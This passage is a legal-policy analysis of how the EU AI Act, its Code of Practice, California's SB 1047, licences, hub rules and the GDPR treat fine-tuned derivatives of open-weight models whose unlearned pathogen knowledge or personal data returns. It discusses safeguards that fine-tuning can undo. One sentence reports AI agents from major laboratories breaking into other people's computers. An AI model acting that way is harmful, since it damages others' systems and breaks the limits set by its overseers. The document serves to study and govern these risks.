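A modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification. Suppose a company trains M1 on 6 trillion tokens of legal text, using more than a third as much compute as the original training. It would have to document the additional training, apply a copyright policy to the legal text and publish a summary of that text. If the company is outside the EU, it would also need a representative there. If it released the modified model under an open-source licence, it would need only the copyright policy and the summary.

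The company wouldn't have to run WMDP-Bio. For a model without systemic risk, a lower compute threshold would therefore require more documentation of training data but no test of whether the removal survived. Critics of the one-third criterion tend to overlook this.

Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), writing as compliance practitioners in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, consider the ordinary duties manageable but point out a timing problem. The developer of a model released before August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, so someone who substantially modifies the model now may owe documentation before the developer does.

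If the original model has systemic risk, a modifier who becomes a provider of such a model must notify the Commission and take on all the Article 55 duties. An open-source licence does not exempt the modifier from these obligations.

| Party | Model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original provider | Copyright policy and training summary, plus documentation unless the release is open-source | All Article 53 duties, plus evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |
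| Modifier who has become a provider | Copyright policy and training summary for the new data, plus documentation of the change unless the release is open-source | All the Article 55 duties for the modified model, plus documentation, copyright policy and summary for the change |
| Modifier who has not | Nothing as a model provider | Nothing as a model provider |

The right-hand column has no intermediate level of duty, so a small company that fine-tunes a very large model either owes nothing or has to run a risk programme designed for the world's biggest AI developers. This may make the Commission reluctant to treat a cheap modification as significant, even if it restored dangerous knowledge. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) gives fine-tuners their own category, alongside model providers, integrators and deployers. The Act has no such category, so it can't assign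 fine-tuners a duty that suits them, such as retesting a claim before repeating it.

Many "open" models also fail the conditions for open-source status. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. A ban on commercial use disqualifies a model, and so does requiring a further licence above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licences do. Optional paid support is allowed. If the woman's company publishes its weights under a suitable licence and sells lessons separately, it can probably keep the exemption, if it ever needs it.

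### What the Code of Practice asks about modification

The Code's safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. Other providers may sign up to it voluntarily, but the developer of M1 does not have to follow it.

Signatories to the Code must always assess four categories of risk, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Their safety measures must be robust enough under adversarial pressure, and the Code gives fine-tuning attacks as an example. The robustness required depends partly on how the provider releases the model, so a refusal that works behind a company's website may be inadequate for downloadable weights. The Code lists filtering the training data as an example of a safety measure.

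Signatories also have to test what a realistic attacker could do with the model, and these tests can include fine-tuning it first. When they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, they must leave a margin for someone bypassing or disabling a safeguard. After release, they have to gather information about how people use the model, and the Code suggests monitoring software repositories and public forums, among other methods. The duty to keep the weights secure ends when the provider publishes them.

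A signatory that relied on unlearning alone for an open-weight model would have trouble meeting these commitments, given the fine-tuning experiments by Hu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. The Code is meant to guard against attackers, not history teachers who restore knowledge by accident, but a removal that withstands a determined attempt to restore biology knowledge would probably also withstand fine-tuning on history quiz questions. A removal tested only with biology text might not, because the form of harmless text can matter more than its subject.

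Together with the Commission's guidelines, these commitments suggest a division of labour. The Commission reasons that an original provider can't foresee the effect of very large changes, which implies that it can foresee the effect of smaller ones and should include them in its own assessment. The Commission doesn't say this explicitly, but Article 55 also suggests it, because it covers risks that may stem from a model's use as well as its development.

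On this reading, the original providers of the most powerful models are responsible, at least on paper, for small changes to those models, because they have to anticipate such changes before release. This responsibility does not extend to smaller models, whose original providers have no duty to assess such risks.

### The gap in the running example

M1 is one of those smaller models. Suppose its developer released it under an open-source licence with a removal claim that would satisfy any tester. The woman's fine-tune scores 45 per cent on WMDP-Bio, a tutoring company downloads it, and schools begin to use it.

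The developer has a copyright policy and has published a training summary. The removal claim is accurate for the file it covers. The woman used 1/250,000 of the compute needed to meet the one-third criterion, so she almost certainly isn't a provider. She states correctly on her page that she fine-tuned M1. Storing the file doesn't make the hub a provider either. The tutoring company didn't train anything. Much of the pathogen knowledge is back, and nobody has broken a duty that the Act places on model providers.

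The result is less alarming than it sounds, because M0 has more of the same knowledge and its developer was free to publish it. The Act doesn't treat pathogen knowledge in an 8-billion-parameter model as a systemic risk, so it gives little basis for blaming the woman for restoring some of it. The problem is that a company chose a model for a property it no longer had, which is more a matter of labelling than of weapons.

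The gap would be more serious if M1 were a much more powerful model and M0 had never been public. The woman's quizzes could then release knowledge that nobody outside the developer could get before. The original provider would have had a duty to foresee this, but if it had tested carefully and still missed her kind of text, it might have done everything the Act requires. The Commission could ask it to withdraw M1, but her fine-tune would stay online. To act against the fine-tune as a model, the Commission would first have to show that her small change was significant enough to make her a provider.

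Endal and colleagues identified this weakness in 2025 and noted that respondents to the Commission's consultation had already raised it. They advise assessing the risks of any modification, whatever its legal status. A cautious modifier would also keep documentation as if she were a provider. Both steps are sensible but not compulsory.

### Duties on whoever builds a product

The Act's separate rules for AI systems apply to the tutoring company even if it never touches the weights.

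Most of the Act's heavy duties apply to high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing what students have learned, especially if the results guide their teaching. An AI tutor that only explains biology probably isn't high-risk, but one that also marks answers and uses the marks to choose the next lesson probably is. Its provider would have to manage foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and would find it hard to justify ignoring the model's ability to explain how to make a virus more dangerous.

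Schools could also acquire these duties by accident. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. A school that started using the company's study aid to grade pupils would become the provider. The company would then have to tell the school about known limitations and failure modes and give it the technical access it reasonably needed, including for testing. The company can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying in advance that its product is not to become a high-risk system.

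Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. That third party can be the model's maker. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended this paragraph of the article, which now expressly lists AI models. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

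Taken literally, this means the company and the woman need a written agreement if her fine-tune is inside a high-risk tutor, even though she isn't a provider. The agreement could require her to disclose her training text and test scores, which would close much of the gap. But companies download models from hubs without contacting the uploader, who may be using a pseudonym. It is also unclear whether the company would need an agreement with the developer of M1, whose model it uses only in altered form.

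Nobody has to follow these rules yet. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the duties for high-risk uses such as education begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. A chatbot that isn't high-risk must already make clear to users that they are talking to a machine, but this duty doesn't cover what the chatbot knows about pathogens.

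One new rule, which has no equivalent for biology, shows how the law could deal with failed removals directly. The 2026 amendments prohibit AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and systems placed on the market without reasonable safety measures against it. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A company that builds an image generator on a derivative must have reasonable measures in the product it sells, even if the original developer filtered the training data or the modifier used very little compute.

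The Commission's guidelines don't cover liability for harm, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive does. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it can be liable as its manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it is more likely to apply to the tutoring company than to a hobbyist. An injured person would still have to show that a defect in the product caused the harm, which would be difficult if someone else did the harm after asking the tutor about viruses.

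### Contracts, licences and hub rules

A private contract can set requirements that the Act doesn't. If the tutoring company commissions a fine-tune from the woman, it can require that the finished model score at most 30 per cent on WMDP-Bio, before and after a brief fine-tuning test, and make her responsible if it scores higher. This works when the buyer knows the seller and both can afford to run the test.

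Most people get models under a standard licence instead. Apache 2.0 and MIT both provide the work "as is", without a warranty, so a company has little basis under them for suing if a removal claim turns out to be false. Apache 2.0 requires a modifier to mark the files they changed. The woman could comply with one sentence, without investigating what her change did.

A developer could write a stricter licence. For M1 it might contain one of these terms:

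- Nobody may use the model to develop biological weapons.
- Anyone who publishes a modified version must state that the removal claim doesn't cover it.
- Nobody may modify the model in a way that restores the removed knowledge.

The first term is compatible with the open-source exemption, because the Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to the public. The second resembles the attribution notices the Commission also accepts, though the guidelines don't mention this kind of notice. The third is more doubtful, because the Commission describes the right to modify as one without "any payment requirements or other restrictions", and its safety exception refers to uses, not modifications. A developer who adopted the third term to protect the removal might therefore lose the exemption. The woman would also have broken this term without knowing,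 since she didn't intend to restore anything.

The second term is the most useful of the three. A modifier can comply without running a test, and the notice would warn the tutoring company in time. But everyone who modifies the model along the lineage would have to pass the term on, and the licence changes that Laufer and colleagues found on Hugging Face show how easily such terms are dropped. To enforce the term, the developer would have to find the breach and care enough to pursue it.

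Hubs have the most practical control over what stays available on their sites. Hugging Face has content rules, lets users report models, and can restrict or remove them. It doesn't require the uploader of a derivative to retest a parent's removal claim. EU law on online platforms requires hosting services to provide a way to report illegal content, but restored biology knowledge doesn't by itself make a model illegal. A hub could still add a warning automatically whenever an uploader declares an unlearned model as a parent. This would take little work and wouldn't imply wrongdoing, but it would miss every derivative with an undeclared parent.

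### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission first holds technical discussions with providers and uses its formal powers if those aren't enough, according to its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. This access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider can't see what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement. The regulation came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings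 Implementing Act*.

Access to weights adds little for the Commission when the weights are already public, since anyone can download M0, M1 and the fine-tune and compare them. Its power to request information is more useful, because only the developer can explain what the training data contained and what a filter removed.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask providers to mitigate risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The article applies only to providers, so the Commission can't use it against the woman while she isn't one. Likewise, a company that builds on a model can formally complain to the AI Office only about the model's provider. Mätzler reports that the office has opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for such companies. The tutoring company could use these to complain about the developer of M1, which did nothing wrong, but it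 couldn't formally complain about the woman under this procedure.

In August, the EU sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said model recalls were possible in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The "first enforcement test" concerned incidents at the laboratories themselves (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*).

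*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about those incidents. It also summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urge the Commission to go as far as market removal and fines if necessary. They complain that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves (a claim to have removed knowledge from a model is one such declaration), and they want the EU to be able to check evaluation results.

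There appears to have been no fine so far and no public case about a derivative, so nobody knows how the Commission would treat a modifier who restored dangerous knowledge with few resources. The absence of fines and cases isn't surprising after four months in which agents from major laboratories were breaking into other people's computers.

### California's alternative

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This duty would have extended to derivatives of their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

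Under the bill, a fine-tune remained the original developer's responsibility unless the modifier used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. A modifier who met both conditions became a developer too. Unmodified copies also counted as derivatives, as did copies with changes other than fine-tuning, presumably including compressed copies.

For a model that only just qualified, California's threshold would have been 30 per cent of the original compute, close to the Commission's third. California would have kept the original developer responsible for every change below that threshold. The EU guidelines establish only that the modifier is normally not a provider in such cases, so any duty on the original provider has to come from elsewhere.

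M0 used about 1/140 of SB 1047's compute threshold, so the bill wouldn't have covered the running example. If M0 had used 2 × 10²⁶ operations and cost enough to qualify, the developer would have had to consider before release whether ordinary fine-tuning could restore M1's pathogen knowledge. Given the published experiments, it probably could have. The developer might therefore have filtered the training data or kept the weights private.

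That incentive is the best argument for the rule. The original developer is the only party who can filter the training data, and usually has the most money and expertise. One set of tests before release can also protect the users of thousands of derivatives, whose makers would otherwise have to run their own tests and probably wouldn't. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, supported the bill.

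Opponents replied that developers can't control what strangers do with a downloaded file. Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's deep-learning team, compared the bill to making the manufacturer of an electric motor liable if someone puts the motor in a bomb. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that developers can't predict every use of a model and that the threat of liability would discourage open releases. Newsom objected instead that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

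Ng's comparison works better for some changes than for others. A modifier who trains a filtered model on virology papers adds something the developer left out, like a bomb-maker adding explosives. But training an unlearned model on history quizzes adds nothing dangerous. The danger was already in the model when the developer released it, behind a safeguard that ordinary use could break, and manufacturers are often held responsible for that kind of defect.

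The bill also required only reasonable care, so a developer who had tested typical fine-tunes, adapters and merges, published the results and warned about the rest would have had a good defence if someone later found a new way to restore the knowledge. Li's worry remains, because nobody could have known in advance how much testing a court would consider reasonable, and a cautious company might have withheld its weights.

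A narrower rule could keep much of the benefit. The developer would be responsible for knowledge that returns after harmless changes it could easily have tested, and the modifier would be responsible for knowledge she adds or any removal claim she repeats. In the running example, the developer of M1 would have to explain why nobody had tried fine-tuning it on quizzes. The woman would not be responsible as long as she didn't claim on her page that the pathogen knowledge was gone.

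## Reaching derivatives that already exist when knowledge is removed later

Rules about new derivatives don't affect the ones people made before the removal. Suppose M0 had been public for a year when its developer released M1. By then people had downloaded M0, compressed it, trained the man's adapter on it and turned it into M0-chat. These copies and derivatives still have the pathogen knowledge, because the unlearning produced a new file without changing existing ones.

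Training M0 on conversations gave M0-chat a new skill but didn't remove any biology knowledge. *Open source AI project*, a page by the French data-protection regulator CNIL, describes the same inheritance for personal data. If a model was trained on a dataset containing personal data, any model derived from that model is likely to contain the data too, and so is any model derived from the second one.

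Phone makers can update phones remotely, but developers cannot do this with weights that people have already downloaded. They can change what new users download, but they can only try to persuade or oblige people with existing copies to replace them.

### Notices, withdrawal and licences

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mark M0 as superseded | Visitors to M0's page | People who already have the file, or who see only a derivative's page |
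| Notify maintainers | Uploaders who declared their link to M0 and read their messages | Makers of undeclared, private or abandoned derivatives |
| Gate or withdraw M0 | People who try to download it from now on | Earlier downloaders, and anyone who finds another copy |
| Ask the hub to act | People who use copies and derivatives on that hub | Users of other hubs and private storage |
| Require updates by licence | People who received M0 under that term | People who received it earlier under other terms, or who ignore the term |

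The easiest step is to add one line, `new_version: dev/M1`, to the metadata of M0's page. Hugging Face then displays a link to M1 on that page. If M1's page later lists a newer version, M0's page links to that one instead. The documentation describes only a link, so a program that downloads M0 by name presumably still gets M0. The developer should also explain the removal at the top of M0's card, because the link doesn't include a reason for the change, and a reader could mistake the removal for an ordinary upgrade and skip it.

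To notify maintainers, the developer first has to find them, starting with the model tree. CNIL's *AI* (2026) describes Genmod, a free CNIL tool that traces a model's ancestors and descendants over any number of generations. A search without a depth limit takes about twenty seconds. CNIL built the tool to find relatives of a model that has memorised personal data, but it would work just as well for a model with pathogen knowledge. It uses public data from Hugging Face, so it probably misses many of the derivatives whose uploaders declared no base model. The notice to maintainers should give M0's file hash, the knowledge removed and the tests used, so that they can check their own models.

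A gate makes people identify themselves before they can download a model. CNIL's *Open source practices in artificial intelligence* (2024) suggests collecting the contact details of people who reuse a model, though it notes that this goes against the spirit of open source. Meta already requires contact details for its Llama models on Hugging Face. If M0's developer had gated it from the start, they would now have a list of people to contact. A gate added a year after release would record only the people who download the model after that.

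Gating can also affect whether a model qualifies for the AI Act's open-source exemption. The European Commission accepts user verification as a safety measure if it doesn't unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin. But it treats compulsory collection of personal data as payment, unless the data serve only the model's security and bring no commercial gain. A user list kept only for safety notices would probably meet those conditions. The developer could lose the exemption if it also used the list for marketing.

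Withdrawing M0 stops downloads from the original page, but people can still get the file from anyone who has re-uploaded it. Withdrawal also makes it harder for careful users to test a derivative or measure how much of the removal update it contains, because they need M0 to do either. The developer can reduce this problem by taking down the weights but leaving the page online, with the hash and M0's test scores.

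The hub can act on files that the developer doesn't control. Exact copies of M0 are easy to identify, even if renamed, because they have the same hash. Fine-tunes and compressed copies have different hashes, so the hub would have to rely on declared links to M0 or compare weights. For M0-chat, whose maker had permission to publish it, a warning on the page seems more proportionate than deletion.

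A licence could require everyone to switch to the newest version within a set period after a notice, such as 60 days. CNIL's 2024 analysis suggests that a licence clause could similarly bind users to take into account requests from people whose data a model contains. The term has to be in the licence from the beginning. If the developer released M0 under Apache 2.0, that permission is irrevocable, and a stricter licence for M1 doesn't change it.

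A compulsory update term fits badly with the AI Act's idea of a free and open-source licence. The Commission wants people to be free to use the model, subject only to attribution, comparable terms for derivatives and proportionate limits on dangerous uses. A compulsory update goes further because it would forbid using M0 even for translation or history lessons. The developer could argue that this is a proportionate safety measure, but I don't expect this argument to succeed for a model without systemic risk.

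A developer that lost the exemption would have extra documentation duties, which a large company may find acceptable. Other developers could offer updates that users are free to ignore. The Commission accepts optional update services, even paid ones, as long as the model stays free to use without them.

### Adding the removal update to a descendant

A maintainer who gets a notice still has to repair the model. The cleanest way is to repeat the chat training on M1, but the maintainer may no longer have the data or the money. The maintainer can instead add the removal update to the existing weights, which requires neither. This gives M0 + u + t, the same combination of removal and chat training as in the suggested repair of the merge.

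Some descendants already contain part of the update. If c is the share already present, the general formula is

repaired model = descendant + (1 − c) × u.

For M0-chat, c is 0, so it needs the whole update, u. For the equal merge of M1 and M0-chat, c is 0.5, so it needs half. For the woman's fine-tune of M1, c is 1, so the formula adds nothing. If the pathogen knowledge has come back, her model needs a different repair, because it already contains the update. Adding u again would make the removal twice as large as the one the developer tested and could damage other abilities.

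The arithmetic takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, which an ordinary computer can manage. But it can only work under several conditions:

- The descendant comes from the version of M0 that the developer unlearned, and its hidden units are still in the same order.
- Its tables have the same shape. A modifier who added words to the vocabulary will have changed the size of some of them.
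- The maintainer has the full-precision weights. Rounding would erase much of a small update in a 4-bit file, so the maintainer has to repair the original, compress it again and test the compressed copy.
- The developer made M1 by unlearning M0. If M1 was instead trained from scratch on filtered text, the difference between the two files isn't a usable update.
- The descendant still responds to the update as M0 did. This is the hardest condition to check, because the developer fitted u to M0's internal activations, and M0-chat's are somewhat different.

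The evidence that this works is thin. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* partially repaired a model that had already been through unlearning, which M0-chat has not. The image-model changes that Ilharco and colleagues combined added skills and didn't remove knowledge. Neither result shows how the method would perform on the many derivatives other people have uploaded to a hub. A maintainer who tries it should run the same tests as for a fine-tune of an unlearned model, including brief fine-tuning to check for suppressed knowledge.

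The method also conflicts with withdrawing M0. While M0 is public, maintainers can calculate u by subtracting M0 from M1. If the developer takes M0 down and publishes u, anyone can subtract u from M1 to recover M0, apart from small rounding errors. The developer could instead send u privately to known maintainers, who would gain little from recovering M0 because their own models already contain the knowledge. But if a maintainer publishes the repaired M0-chat beside the old one, the difference between the two files is again u, so the maintainer should remove the old version when publishing the new one.

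Adapters are simpler. The man's users can load his adapter on M1 instead of M0 and test the combination.

### When the removed knowledge is personal data

The AI Act does not require M1's developer to tell M0-chat's maker that pathogen knowledge has been removed. For personal data, however, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contains a duty to notify recipients of an erasure. For example, a retired judge might ask the developer to delete their home address, which M0 has memorised.

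Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure in certain cases, for example if someone processed their data unlawfully. The controller, who decides why and how to process the data, must erase them. Under Article 17(2), a controller that made the data public and has to erase them must also take reasonable steps to inform other controllers that the person wants copies and links erased. What is reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. Article 19 requires the controller to notify everyone to whom it disclosed the data of the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

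For open weights, Article 19 fits people the developer can identify, such as those who registered for access, while Article 17(2) fits strangers who downloaded the model from a public page. A developer who can find M0-chat through the model tree would struggle to justify not messaging its maker. Both provisions require the developer to inform others, but not to ensure they delete anything.

These duties apply to the weights only if the weights contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explained how to assess this in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chances of extracting someone's data from it and of getting the data through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means anyone is reasonably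 likely to use to obtain the data. They may demand more testing of a public model, because an unknown number of people can attack it with unknown methods.

The EDPB adds that passing a test is evidence only that a model resists the attacks tested. The developer therefore takes a risk in calling M1 anonymous after unlearning the address. If an ordinary fine-tune can bring the address back, a regulator could reasonably count fine-tuning among the means likely to be used to recover it, even though M1 itself never reveals the address.

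CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) applies the same test but takes account of cost. A developer may in principle refuse to erase a public figure from a large language model if that would require very expensive retraining. But if a model for insurers reveals the financial settlement of a person's claim, the controller must in principle offer a solution. The judge's case is closer to the insurance example, because a home address is private and disclosing it could be dangerous. Any objection based on the cost of retraining is also weaker when unlearning is available. CNIL warns that if the techniques improve, developers may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

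CNIL considers retraining the most effective answer. A developer normally has one month to respond to a request and can take two more months for complex cases. If retraining is disproportionate, CNIL recommends filtering the output, provided nobody can bypass the filter. That rules out filters for open weights, so the developer of M0 needs a new set of weights.

The guidance then asks the developer to supply the updated model to its users, if necessary under a contract that obliges them to use only a regularly updated version, and to encourage people with earlier versions to delete or replace them. Such a contract is hard to reconcile with the Commission's definition of an open-source licence, although the Commission's guidelines interpret only the AI Act and don't override data-protection law. Leaving M0 online is also much harder to defend for personal data than for pathogen knowledge,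 because every new download spreads the address further.

A notice can cause harm. If the developer tells hundreds of maintainers that M0 reveals this judge's address, they learn whose address to ask the model for. CNIL sees a related danger in lists of blocked names, because changes in a model's output can show who objected. It is safer to group several requests into one release and tell maintainers to replace M0, without naming anyone.

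### When a reuser becomes answerable

The GDPR has no equivalent of the one-third criterion. M0-chat's maker may be responsible for the personal data in the model even if it used negligible compute. The EDPB says that when a controller acquires a model and then processes the personal data in it, regulators should assess that controller and the developer separately. *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), also by CNIL, likewise gives everyone in the chain who handles or uses such a model their own duties.

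A company that builds M0-chat into a product is therefore answerable from the start if the judge's address can be extracted. The EDPB says the company should check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found that the developer broke the law, and that the check should be more thorough when the risk to people is greater. After receiving a notice about M0, the company can hardly claim it had no reason to check.

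The position of hobbyists is less clear. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, which should cover someone who runs M0-chat at home. CNIL's 2024 analysis leaves open whether the exemption also covers private volunteers in open-source projects. In *Lindqvist* (2003), decided under the GDPR's predecessor, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing personal data on the internet for an indefinite audience is not a household activity. By that reasoning, the exemption would not cover uploading M0-chat to a public hub.

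A small maintainer may be held responsible even if it can't retrain a model. CNIL acknowledges that users of open models are not in the best position to carry out a request, and wants the original provider to do what it can to make the request take effect along the whole chain. The maintainer can still switch to M1, try the removal update or take the model down. If a model has led to a serious breach, CNIL can require that it be retrained or removed.

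CNIL has yet to settle much of the detail. In its *Synthèse des contributions* (2025), a summary of consultation responses, it promised a new guidance sheet on releasing open-source models. Its 2026 agenda still included clarifying how the GDPR applies to models that aren't anonymous, according to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*. According to the notice that accompanies Genmod, *Un outil pour explorer la généalogie des modèles d'IA en source ouverte*, CNIL wants to study how people could exercise their rights in open-source AI.

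The relearning experiments suggest another case, in which the developer declares M1 anonymous and a harmless fine-tune then brings back the judge's address. CNIL says that a provider may escape liability if it documented a sufficient analysis, an unforeseeable advance in technique later made extraction possible, and it handled the breach properly. That defence would be difficult here because researchers have since 2024 been publishing examples of fine-tuning restoring unlearned text.
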